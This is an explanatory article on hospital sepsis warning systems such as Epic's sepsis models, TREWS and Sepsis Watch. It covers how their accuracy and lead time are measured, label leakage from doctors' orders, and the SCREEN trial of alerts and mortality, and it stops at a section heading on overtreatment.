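# Sepsis warning systems in hospitals and their effect on physicians' diagnostic skill

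## What is sepsis, and what does a hospital warning system do?

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure that occurs when the body's response to an infection becomes dysregulated and damages the body itself. The infection usually begins in the lungs, urinary tract, gut or skin. Many hospitals now use sepsis warning systems, programs that estimate each patient's risk of sepsis from the health record and alert staff when the risk is high. Hospitals install them to treat patients sooner. Whether they lead to earlier treatment is still disputed, as is whether clinicians who rely on the alerts get worse at recognising sepsis unaided.

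At least 1.7 million adults in the United States develop sepsis each year, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *About Sepsis* page. At least 350,000 of them die in the hospital or leave it for hospice care. One in three adults who die in an American hospital had sepsis during the stay, though it did not necessarily cause their death. In septic shock, the most severe form, the circulation collapses. *The Hospitalist* reports in-hospital mortality above 10% for sepsis and above 40% for septic shock.

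Worldwide figures are much less certain. *Global, regional, and national sepsis incidence and mortality, 1990–2021* (GBD 2021 Global Sepsis Collaborators, 2025) estimates that there were 166 million cases and 21.4 million sepsis-related deaths in 2021, nearly a third of all deaths. The current international treatment guideline, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), still gives about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. Both estimates come from statistical models because no one counts sepsis cases directly worldwide. The newer model counts more cases in which the records show an infection and a failing organ but don't mention sepsis. It estimates 128 million cases and 14.1 million deaths for 2019, before the pandemic, so the broader definition seems to explain most of the difference in cases, and COVID-19 most of the difference in deaths.

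### Why recognition is hard and speed matters

The CDC lists the signs of sepsis as fever or shivering, a fast heart rate, shortness of breath, clammy skin, confusion, and severe pain. Each has other common causes. Heart failure makes people breathless, a clot in the lung speeds up the pulse, and a new drug can confuse an elderly patient. Prescott and colleagues write that the diagnosis can be straightforward when the infection is obvious and has clearly caused the organ trouble. It becomes difficult when nobody has confirmed an infection and something else could explain the failing organ.

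No laboratory test can show for certain whether a patient has sepsis, and the guideline panel advises clinicians never to rule it in or out on a single test. Blood cultures, in which a laboratory tries to grow bacteria from the patient's blood, come back positive in only about 10–20% of patients with sepsis, and they usually take a day or more. Doctors have to decide before then, based on the patient's history, the examination and whatever results they have.

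Doctors also have to decide fast, though exactly how fast is unclear. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Most research of this kind compares patients who happened to be treated early with those treated late, and the two groups differ in other ways. For the guideline, Prescott and colleagues drew on a meta-analysis of 42 observational studies with 190,896 patients and added four more studies. Earlier antibiotics were associated with fewer deaths, most consistently in septic shock, but the confidence intervals included no difference. Two of the added studies were randomised trials, and neither showed a mortality benefit. However, most of their patients were not in shock, and the early and late groups received antibiotics well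 under three hours apart. The panel rated the certainty of the evidence as very low but still recommended giving antibiotics quickly because sepsis is so deadly.

Antibiotics also do harm. They can cause severe allergic reactions and *C. difficile* infection, a bowel infection that is occasionally fatal, and every course adds to the pressure that breeds resistant bacteria. Between 10% and 30% of patients whom doctors initially treat for sepsis turn out to have no bacterial infection, so they run these risks for nothing. The guideline therefore ties urgency to likelihood:

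- For possible septic shock, or for sepsis that is probable or definite, antibiotics should start immediately, ideally within an hour.
- For possible sepsis without shock, doctors should investigate quickly and give antibiotics within three hours if they still suspect infection.
- When infection is unlikely and there is no shock, they should hold off and keep watching.

An alert that merely hurries everyone along would get the last two groups wrong.

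### Scores and definitions

Clinicians used simple scores to decide which patients to worry about long before machine learning. For example, Mrs Hale, an invented patient aged 71, arrives at an emergency department at two in the afternoon with a cough and three days of exhaustion. Her temperature is 38.3 °C, her pulse is 104, her breathing rate is 22 a minute and her blood pressure is 108/64. Her oxygen saturation is 94% without extra oxygen, and she is fully alert.

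SIRS, the systemic inflammatory response syndrome, is the oldest score in common use. *Sepsis in the burn patient* gives its four criteria: a temperature above 38 °C or below 36 °C, a heart rate above 90, a breathing rate above 20, and an abnormal white blood cell count. A patient has SIRS if they meet at least two. Mrs Hale meets three before any laboratory results arrive, but many people with influenza would too.

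The quick SOFA, or qSOFA, is positive when a patient has at least two of three signs: altered mental state, systolic blood pressure (the upper figure) of 100 mmHg or less, and a breathing rate of at least 22 breaths a minute. She has one, so her qSOFA is negative.

NEWS2, the British National Early Warning Score, gives points for breathing rate, oxygen saturation, use of extra oxygen, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature. It is designed to detect deterioration from any cause. Mrs Hale scores 6, and a score of 5 or more calls for urgent review.

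The full Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score needs blood results. It grades each of six systems from 0 to 4: lungs, clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys. When Mrs Hale's results arrive, they show mild kidney impairment (1 point) and a slightly low blood oxygen level (1 point), for a total of 2.

So the same woman is positive on SIRS, urgent on NEWS2, negative on qSOFA and just over the threshold on SOFA. Prescott and colleagues recommend SIRS, NEWS2 or their close relatives over qSOFA as a single screening tool, because qSOFA misses too many cases. In a comparison of 221,429 ambulance records that they cite, NEWS2 detected 73% of patients with sepsis and qSOFA detected 23%. But only 6.5% of the patients NEWS2 flagged had sepsis.

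Researchers need a formal definition of sepsis to test a warning system against, and three are in wide use. Singer, Deutschman and colleagues (2016) published the one researchers use most in *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)*. In studies of health records, Sepsis-3 means a suspected infection, which researchers infer from orders for cultures and antibiotics, plus a rise of at least 2 points in the SOFA score. They assume a baseline of zero unless the patient already had organ dysfunction. SEP-1, a quality measure that American hospitals must report to the federal agency that runs Medicare, is based on two or more SIRS criteria together with organ dysfunction. The CDC's Adult Sepsis Event, which is used for surveillance, requires a blood culture, a sustained course of antibiotics and organ dysfunction at around the same time, so its criteria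 for infection are stricter than those of Sepsis-3.

The number of sepsis cases counted depends heavily on the definition. Dutta and colleagues applied all three definitions to the same 198,494 hospital encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the Boston area, and found 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3, 3,881 under the Adult Sepsis Event and 2,366 under SEP-1. Sepsis-3 and the Adult Sepsis Event both depend on what clinicians ordered, so they don't count a patient whose sepsis nobody suspected and who never had cultures or antibiotics.

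### From the record to the bedside

In the emergency department, a nurse types Mrs Hale's vital signs into the electronic health record. Blood results follow at three o'clock. The warning system uses these entries, along with her age, earlier diagnoses and medication. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adds nursing notes to the usual list of inputs. The software has no record that she looks grey, or that her daughter says she is not herself, unless somebody writes it down.

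The software then computes a score. Suppose the hospital uses version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic, a large American supplier of health record software. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, using 66 features of the record. A higher score means a higher risk, but the score is not a percentage, so a 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. Mrs Hale scores 8 on arrival and 19 after the blood results. At a quarter to four, after a nurse records a blood pressure of 96/58, she scores 31.

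That crosses her hospital's threshold of 25. Each hospital sets its own, and a lower threshold catches more sepsis but produces more false alerts. Epic recommended 25 for a first evaluation. Dutta and colleagues, however, used a version trained on their own hospitals' patients and found the best balance at 9, a score that about a fifth of all encounters reached.

The system then sends an alert, which may be a pop-up in the record, a message to a nurse's phone or a line on a screen that a central team watches, depending on the hospital. Some hospitals run a "code sepsis", in which a small team comes to the bedside in response to an alert or a clinician's concern. Many hospitals also let staff mute further alerts on a patient for some hours.

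A doctor then has to examine her. The doctor hears crackles at the base of the right lung, notes the falling blood pressure and judges that she probably has sepsis from pneumonia. She has blood cultures taken and receives antibiotics and fluids within the hour. If the doctor had instead found swollen ankles, a history of heart failure and no sign of infection, the doctor should have withheld antibiotics and treated her heart, even with the same score of 31. The doctor may also have suspected sepsis on first seeing her at twenty past two, in which case the alert added nothing to the diagnosis. Suspecting sepsis before an alert, or without one, is called unprompted recognition, and it is the skill that reliance on alerts might erode.

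### Rules and learned models

The simplest warning systems are rule-based. People write the criteria, for example two SIRS signs plus low blood pressure, and the software checks them, so anyone can trace why an alert fired. For a machine-learned system, developers take many thousands of past records, label each stay as sepsis or not, and let an algorithm find the combination of features that best separates the two groups. The inputs vary widely between models. Bignami, Berdini and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, review one model that uses six vital signs and another that uses 168 features. A learned model can pick up patterns that people would not have thought to write into a rule, but it also reproduces any quirks in its training records, including the definition of sepsis used to label them.

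Five machine-learned systems appear repeatedly in the research. Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model is a regression formula that adds up patient features, using the same weights in every hospital. Version 2, which Epic released in November 2022, combines many small decision trees and can be retrained on a hospital's own patients. TREWS, the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System from Johns Hopkins University, prompts clinicians to record whether they agree with an alert. COMPOSER, from the University of California San Diego, is a neural network that withholds a prediction when a patient's data differ too much from its training data. Sepsis Watch, at Duke University's hospitals, sends a neural network's output to specialist nurses, who telephone the emergency doctor.

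Epic's models are probably the most widely used. By May 2025, 125 health care organisations were running version 1 and 78 were running version 2, according to company figures reported by Dutta and colleagues.

### How researchers measure accuracy

Tuttle and colleagues tested version 2 on 31,951 stays in three hospitals near Boston, counting a stay as flagged if the score reached 25. For patients who developed sepsis, only scores in the eight hours before onset counted. (They used Sepsis-3, although they describe its organ-failure part as a rise in qSOFA rather than SOFA.) The rates they report work out to these counts:

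| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 650 | 3,832 | 4,482 |
| Not flagged | 399 | 27,070 | 27,469 |
| Total | 1,049 | 30,902 | 31,951 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the system flags, here 650 of 1,049, or 62%. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag, here 27,070 of 30,902, or 87.6%. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct, here 650 of 4,482 flagged stays, or 14.5%. The system raised about six false flags for every true one.

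A specificity of nearly 88% sounds good, so the low PPV can come as a surprise. The reason is that sepsis is rare among all the people who pass through a hospital:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The prevalence of sepsis in these hospitals was 3.3%. If it were 10%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the PPV would rise to about 36%. The PPV also depends on whether one counts alerts or patients. A patient can trigger several alerts in one stay, so the share of alerts that are correct may differ greatly from the share of flagged patients who have sepsis.

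All three measures change with the threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It does not depend on how rare sepsis is, so a system can have a high AUROC and still produce mostly false alerts.

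Lead time is how long the first alert comes before a chosen end point. Some studies use sepsis onset as the end point, and others use the moment when clinicians recognised the sepsis themselves. Onset is also hard to pinpoint. Dutta and colleagues dated Sepsis-3 onset from the first qualifying culture or antibiotic, so a doctor was probably already suspicious by then.

Both Boston studies ran the model in silent mode, meaning it scored live patients but staff never saw the output. This kept the model's alerts from influencing the diagnoses used to test it. A visible alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of what makes a patient count as a sepsis case.

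Testing a system in silent mode, with its alerts switched off, cannot show how clinicians will act once the alerts are on. Two problems may then arise, automation bias and deskilling. Automation bias means following a wrong output, or missing a problem because the system did not report it. For example, a doctor might send a patient with early sepsis home because no alert appeared. Deskilling means losing an ability, and it would have occurred if doctors recognised sepsis less well without the alerts than they did before the hospital introduced them.

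## How accurate are the warnings, and do they come before doctors suspect sepsis?

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, write that health systems commonly install such tools without first testing them on their own patients. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 2,552 of them with sepsis. Dutta and colleagues cite the main results. The model had an AUROC of 0.63, and at an alert threshold of 6 it flagged 33% of the stays with sepsis (its sensitivity). Of all the stays it flagged, 12% involved sepsis (its PPV).

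The Michigan researchers also compared the model with ordinary care and found that most of the septic patients it flagged received antibiotics on time. Only 183 did not, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment was late.

Epic disputed the test. A spokesperson quoted by TechTarget said the model is meant to find patients who are hard to recognise, and that the 183 were people whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. That is a fair point, though it concerns only 7% of the septic patients. Epic also objected that the hospital had not tuned the model and had picked a threshold that flagged too many patients. This objection is less convincing, because Epic itself recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and a higher one would have missed even more cases than the two thirds the model already missed.

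Epic's own analysis had given better results, but it defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes alone. A billing code shows that a patient had sepsis during the stay but not when, so the codes can't distinguish an early warning from a late one. Dutta and colleagues also cite a study by another team that used diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83 for the same model.

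Version 1 did no better in two public emergency departments in Houston, where its alerts were live throughout 2023. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits, of which 5,433 met a Sepsis-3 definition. No alert fired in 3,180 of those. The definition requires that clinicians ordered both blood cultures and antibiotics, so in nearly 60% of the recorded cases they recognised at least a possible infection without an alert. When an alert did fire for a septic patient, it came after onset about half the time, and the median lead time was zero minutes. Only 550 patients developed sepsis within six hours after an alert. Ostermayer and colleagues put the sensitivity for that window at 14.7%, but they left out 1,703 septic patients whose alert came at some other time. Including them would lower it to about 10%.

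### How a model can learn from doctors' orders

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested whether version 1 could pick out septic patients before their doctors had acted. They used 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and measured the model's accuracy three times, discarding more of the later scores each time. The strictest test kept only scores from before the first order for a blood culture, antibiotics, intravenous fluids or a lactate test. (Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen, and doctors often measure it when they suspect sepsis.)

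| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV per stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until clinicians' first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is no better than chance. In 85% of the septic stays, clinicians had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria, so many of the predictions in the middle row came after a doctor had acted. Researchers usually report something like the middle row because they count a score computed before onset as a prediction.

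A model can come to depend on doctors' actions without anyone intending it. The record of a hospital stay includes measurements of the patient, such as pulse and temperature, and actions by the staff, such as ordering a culture or starting an antibiotic. A training algorithm gives weight to either kind of data if it helps separate septic stays from the rest. Doctors' orders separate them very well, because doctors order cultures for patients they think are infected.

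An invented example shows how well a model can score using only doctors' orders. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and doctors order blood cultures for 40 of those 50 and for 95 of the other 950. A model that checks only whether a culture was ordered would flag 135 patients and be right about 40 of them, for a PPV of 30%. Its sensitivity would be 80%, its specificity 90%, and its AUROC 0.85. It would easily outperform version 1 without using any measurements of the patients' bodies, while flagging only patients whose doctors had already considered infection.

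A model that reacts to a doctor's orders can still appear to predict sepsis, because researchers may date the onset later than the orders. Suppose Mrs Hale's hospital used such a model. At twenty past two her doctor suspects sepsis and orders cultures and antibiotics, and at half past two her score crosses the threshold. At three o'clock her blood results bring her SOFA score to 2, and researchers later date the onset of her sepsis to that moment. They credit the model with half an hour of warning, even though the doctor suspected sepsis ten minutes before the model did.

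Researchers call this label leakage because information about the answer leaks into the inputs. Version 1 was open to it because its inputs included antibiotics. Kamran and colleagues also tested each type of order separately, keeping only scores from before that order. The AUROC fell furthest, to 0.53, with blood culture orders and hardly fell, to 0.61, with fluid orders. Doctors tend to order cultures when they strongly suspect an infection, so we would expect this pattern if the scores depended on that suspicion. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Tjandra warns that testing a model on data from after doctors form that suspicion "can make the model's performance appear strong" without helping clinicians in practice.

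Leakage probably explains only part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47, because less data is also available earlier in a stay. The median septic patient had 22 orders on record at the time of the first treatment order and 79 when the sepsis criteria were met. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without orders. Its AUROC also fell, by 0.09 (from 0.60 to 0.51), compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, so more than half of the fall in Epic's model may come from having less data earlier in the stay. Neither model could identify septic patients whom nobody had noticed yet, which is what matters most to a doctor.

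### Version 2 in four health systems

Dutta and colleagues report that version 2 still uses medication and procedures as inputs, so leakage remained possible and researchers had to check for it. Wong and colleagues did so in the largest test so far, with 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), six Emory hospitals in Georgia, and MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital that serves many poor patients. All four sites had tuned the model locally. To compare them fairly, Wong and colleagues set each site's threshold to give 60% sensitivity.

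| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before onset | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians' first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead time over onset (hours) | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Median lead time over clinicians' first order (hours) | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

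Version 2 is clearly the better model. On the same patients, version 1 had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 and a PPV between 7% and 14%. When Wong and colleagues discarded every score after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, version 2's AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, so its accuracy doesn't depend mainly on orders doctors have already placed.

The sites differ a great deal, though. A hospital with patients like Michigan's that used Emory's threshold of 37 would miss far more than 40% of its cases. Accuracy was lowest at Michigan and OHSU, the two specialist referral centres, where patients are more complex and sepsis more often begins after admission. Wong and colleagues think the model detects infections that patients bring from home better than those that begin in hospital.

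The 60% sensitivity also leaves out some septic patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the model's scores during the first hour unless a blood count is available, because those scores are unstable. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour without a blood count. These patients accounted for 30% of all septic encounters at Michigan and 10% at Emory. Counting them as missed would lower sensitivity from 60% to about 42% at Michigan and about 54% at Emory.

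### How far ahead of the doctors is it?

The median lead times of 1.4 to 7.1 hours are the most direct evidence that alerts can come before doctors suspect sepsis, but they cover only patients whose sepsis the model detected. At OHSU, a quarter of those patients had no lead time.

Doctors could also see the alerts during the study. If an alert fires at noon and prompts a doctor to order a lactate test at one o'clock, the recorded lead time is one hour, even if the doctor would have ordered the test at five past one anyway and the alert saved only five minutes. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have changed how often and when doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, but point out that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the four sites switched from version 1 alerts to version 2. This suggests that version 2 did not create many extra sepsis diagnoses, but it is little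 evidence of whether the alerts changed when doctors placed their orders.

Tests in silent mode, where doctors don't see the alerts, avoid this problem. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found that warnings came a median of 3.4 hours before Sepsis-3 onset. They dated onset from the first qualifying culture or antibiotic, so this is in effect a lead over the doctors' own action. However, they used a low threshold that flagged a fifth of all encounters. Tuttle and colleagues found a median lead of 2 hours, using a threshold of 25 and a version without local tuning.

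Even a silent test can only measure when a doctor places an order, and a doctor who suspects sepsis may wait for a chest X-ray and order antibiotics two hours later. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey that came closer to measuring suspicion. The survey used written vignettes of eight real sepsis cases and asked 153 clinicians at three medical centres when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before Sepsis-3 onset. Clinicians reading a vignette in a sepsis survey are more alert to sepsis than busy doctors are, so doctors probably suspect it later than that in practice. Still, a warning that arrives two or four hours before onset may reach a doctor who has suspected sepsis for some time.

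Dutta and colleagues also repeated the Michigan test of discarding scores recorded after doctors first acted. For Sepsis-3, accuracy did not fall when they kept only scores from before the first culture or antibiotic order, and they conclude that version 2, unlike version 1, does not lose accuracy when doctors' actions are removed. But this test removes almost no scores, because onset was already dated from those same orders. Doctors often order lactate earlier, so keeping only scores from before the first lactate order is a more informative test. It lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75.

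The area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average PPV across all levels of sensitivity, rose from 0.24 to 0.38 while the AUROC fell. Both changes would occur if the patients who remained in the analysis were generally sicker and more of them had sepsis, because they would be harder for the model to rank but more of its flags would be right. In that case, the lower AUROC partly reflects a different mix of patients. An AUROC of 0.75 is still well above chance and much better than version 1's in Michigan.

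The choice of sepsis definition changed the results about as much. With the same model and the same patients, Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.94 for SEP-1, 0.89 for Sepsis-3 and 0.85 for the Adult Sepsis Event. The PPV, the share of flags that were correct, was 11.4% for Sepsis-3, 6.8% for SEP-1 and 5.9% for the Adult Sepsis Event. Sepsis-3 had the highest PPV largely because it counts the most cases and the model was trained on it. Hospitals could therefore form very different impressions of the same software depending on whether they see its AUROC or its PPV.

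### Why so few individual scores are right

The PPVs of 13% to 26% in the four health systems are the percentages of encounters with a score above the threshold at any point in which the patient also developed sepsis at any point. Wong and colleagues also calculated the PPV for individual scores, counting a high score as correct only if sepsis began within the next four hours. That PPV was 2% to 4%. Staff would have to evaluate 24 to 69 high scores to find one followed by sepsis within four hours.

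The drop has two causes. First, the model produces a score every 15 minutes, so a four-hour window holds at most 16 scores. If a patient's score stays high for a full day before sepsis begins, the last 16 high scores count as correct and the first 80 as false, even though the model was right about the patient. Second, a patient who never develops sepsis but whose score stays high for a day adds 96 more false scores.

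The other cause is prevalence. About 3% of encounters involve sepsis, but the share of individual scores that sepsis follows within four hours is far smaller. At Emory the sensitivity per score was 44% and the specificity was 97%. For these to yield a PPV of 4%, only about 3 scores in 1,000 can have come in the four hours before sepsis:

PPV = (0.44 × 0.003) ÷ [(0.44 × 0.003) + (0.03 × 0.997)] ≈ 0.04

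With a longer window, staff would need to evaluate fewer high scores to find a true one, 21 to 35 at 12 hours and 4 to 8 over the whole stay. The right figure depends on how the hospital uses the alert. The whole-stay figure works for someone who adds patients to a watch list once a day. The four-hour figure is closer for a nurse who gets an alert by phone and must decide whether to go to the bedside now, although most hospitals mute repeat alerts, so the nurse won't receive every high score.

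Counting by patient also inflates the AUROC. Tuttle and colleagues found 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction at the same hospitals. They attribute the gap to how a per-patient analysis selects scores. For a patient with sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores any false alarm earlier in the stay. For everyone else, it uses the highest score of the whole stay, but the median stay for these patients was under five hours, which leaves little time for a false alarm. When they simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC per prediction dropped to 0.53 because early false alerts muted later correct ones.

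Some per-prediction results are better. Wong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 at four hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 at eight. Both used locally tuned models, whereas Tuttle and colleagues used the general version. They also calculated accuracy separately for each hour of the stay and then averaged the results, so the figures are not directly comparable.

### The cases nobody suspected

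All of these figures depend on a list of which patients had sepsis, and a Sepsis-3 list excludes patients for whom nobody ordered cultures and antibiotics, however ill they are.

Two hypothetical patients have the same infection and the same failing kidneys. The first patient's doctor suspects sepsis and orders cultures and antibiotics. The second patient's doctor blames the kidney failure on a new blood pressure drug and orders neither, and the patient dies two days later. Researchers count only the first patient as having sepsis, so they would record a warning for the second patient as a false positive and no warning as a correct negative.

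Wong and colleagues list among their limitations that their analysis covers only sepsis that clinicians eventually treated. An alert for a septic patient whom doctors never treat therefore counts as a false alarm, even though these are the patients an alert could help most, and the system is scored as correct when it and the doctors both miss the sepsis. Nobody knows how many cases the analysis leaves out. The omission could also hide deskilling. If doctors came to rely on the alerts and stopped noticing sepsis without them, the patients they missed would not be counted, and the system's measured sensitivity would go up.

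Live alerts can distort the list in the other direction. If a false alert leads a cautious doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, those orders can then count as evidence that the alert was right. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, describe a related problem with Sepsis Watch at Duke. The system may prompt treatment for patients who never develop sepsis, and those actions then enter the records on which Duke would retrain the model. Sendak and colleagues describe correcting for such feedback loops as an open research question.

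Sepsis Watch has had fewer independent tests than Epic's models. Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*, validated the underlying model at Duke, where it was developed. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a review, describes a later test on 205,005 encounters in four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system that had no part in building the model. Wong and colleagues write that the reported accuracy of Sepsis Watch, TREWS and COMPOSER has generally been better than that of version 2 of Epic's model. This ranking is rough at best, because the studies used different patients and the results depend heavily on the definition of sepsis and the unit of counting.

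### The Bayesian Health device

Studies can rely less on doctors' orders to identify sepsis if physicians read the records afterwards and decide who had it. Bayesian Health, which sells TREWS, did this to get the device through review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The summary that the FDA (2026) published with its clearance in April 2026 covers 7,732 encounters at four hospitals. Software set aside the encounters that showed no sign of infection with organ dysfunction. Physicians judged the rest and checked a sample of those set aside. Reviewers can identify cases that the treating doctor missed, but only from what staff measured and wrote down.

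| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 185 | 784 | 969 |
| Not flagged in time | 48 | 6,715 | 6,763 |
| Total | 233 | 7,499 | 7,732 |

The device flagged 185 of the 233 septic encounters (79.4% sensitivity) and did not flag 6,715 of the 7,499 non-septic encounters (89.5% specificity). About 19% of the 969 flagged encounters were septic, which is the positive predictive value per encounter.

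The device produced 1,895 flags, and a patient could receive more than one. Only 221 flags were on septic patients within 24 hours of onset, a PPV of 11.7% per flag. A hospital could therefore accurately tell its staff either that one in five flagged patients has sepsis or that one in nine flags is correct.

A flag counted as correct if it came within 24 hours before or after onset, so some of the 221 may have appeared after the sepsis had begun. The summary doesn't report whether, or by how long, the flags preceded clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis. The device's 115 inputs include medications, procedures and requests for specialist advice, so its scores could partly reflect what doctors already suspected, as with version 1 of Epic's model. The summary doesn't report a test that excluded scores from after the doctors' first orders.

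Sensitivity, at 74.2%, also fell short of the target set before the study. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval had to be above 80% for both sensitivity and specificity, and only specificity met this target, at 88.8%. With only 233 septic encounters, the device would have needed to catch roughly 85% of them to meet the sensitivity target.

The FDA still cleared the Bayesian device, based on what the summary calls the totality of its performance, including the results per flag. This route to market requires a new device to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale, in this case the Sepsis ImmunoScore made by Prenosis. Doctors use the ImmunoScore once, on patients for whom they have already ordered a blood culture because they suspect sepsis. Sepsis is much more common in that group than among all arriving patients, about 3% of whom had it, and this difference alone gives the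 ImmunoScore a higher PPV. The FDA allowed for the difference and judged the Bayesian device's flags to be equivalent. Its reasoning about prevalence is sound, but the ImmunoScore cannot run until a doctor suspects sepsis, so equivalence to it is not evidence that the new device warns doctors before they suspect sepsis.

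## Do sepsis warnings save lives?

An alert can save a life only if it changes how staff treat the patient and that change helps. To test this, researchers have to compare similar patients with and without alerts, ideally assigning the alerts at random. Several hospitals have run such trials, but most were too small to measure the effect on deaths precisely. The only large trial tested one of the crudest warning scores in use.

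### The SCREEN trial

Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues ran that trial, called SCREEN, on the wards of five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021, and published it in *JAMA*. Their alert fired when a patient's record showed at least two of the three qSOFA signs within 12 hours. According to the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the alert went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team, and both the bedside nurse and a physician had to acknowledge it.

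Every ward was going to get the alert eventually, so the researchers randomised the order in which wards got it, a design known as a stepped-wedge trial. They divided 45 wards into nine groups of five. For the first two months, the software ran in silent mode on every ward. One more group then switched its alerts on in each new period until all had them. The pandemic disrupted this schedule, so the researchers lengthened two periods. They also left out data from wards that were serving as intensive care units.

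*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, an independent appraisal of the trial by Critical Care Reviews, reports that 937 of 29,442 patients (3.2%) on wards with visible alerts died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 961 of 30,613 (3.1%) on wards without them. The trial's main result, however, was an adjusted relative risk of death of 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93), meaning that the alerts lowered the risk by 15%.

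Both results can hold because the two groups were in hospital at different times. Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really*, a physician's critique of the trial, points out that most of the unscreened patients came in 2019 and early 2020 and most of the screened patients in late 2020 and early 2021. On admission, 11.8% of screened patients had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% of unscreened patients. More of them also had weakened immune systems (22.7% against 15.8%). If the later patients were more likely to die whatever the staff did, then an equal death rate means the alerts did some good. Invented numbers show how this works:

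| | Without alerts | With alerts |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 240 deaths in 8,000 patients (3.0%) | 51 deaths in 2,000 patients (2.55%) |
| Second year | 80 deaths in 2,000 patients (4.0%) | 272 deaths in 8,000 patients (3.4%) |
| Both years | 320 deaths in 10,000 patients (3.2%) | 323 deaths in 10,000 patients (3.2%) |

In each year, the death rate is 15% lower with alerts. The overall rates are the same only because most patients with alerts came in the deadlier year.

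The SCREEN researchers therefore had good reason to adjust for time, as they had planned to do. But the result depends on how well their statistical model captured the effect of time. In the first period no ward had visible alerts and in the last period every ward did, so only the periods in between allow a direct comparison. Such models also usually assume that time affects all wards alike. That is a strong assumption in a pandemic, especially since the *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* notes that the hospitals assigned some wards to COVID-19 patients. The differences between screened and unscreened patients were also mixed. The same software ran on all wards, but 14.6% of screened patients triggered an alert, compared with 17.6% of unscreened patients, which suggests that the screened patients were less ill in some respects.

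The estimated benefit also looks surprisingly large given how little the alerts changed care. Critical Care Reviews reports one death avoided for every 206 patients screened. About 30 of those 206 would have triggered an alert. Going by the trial's raw percentages, the alerts led to about two more of those 30 patients receiving intravenous fluids within 12 hours, one more having a lactate test in that time, and three more starting new antibiotics at some point during the stay.

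The alerts may have helped in ways these percentages don't measure, such as getting patients antibiotics sooner or prompting nurses and doctors to talk to each other. Some patients also moved between wards, and physicians acknowledged alerts for about 13% of the comparison group patients who triggered one. Both would make the difference between the groups look smaller than it was. Still, the true reduction in deaths is probably less than 15%.

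### Harms from overtreatment

The trial also measured complications, and several became more common:

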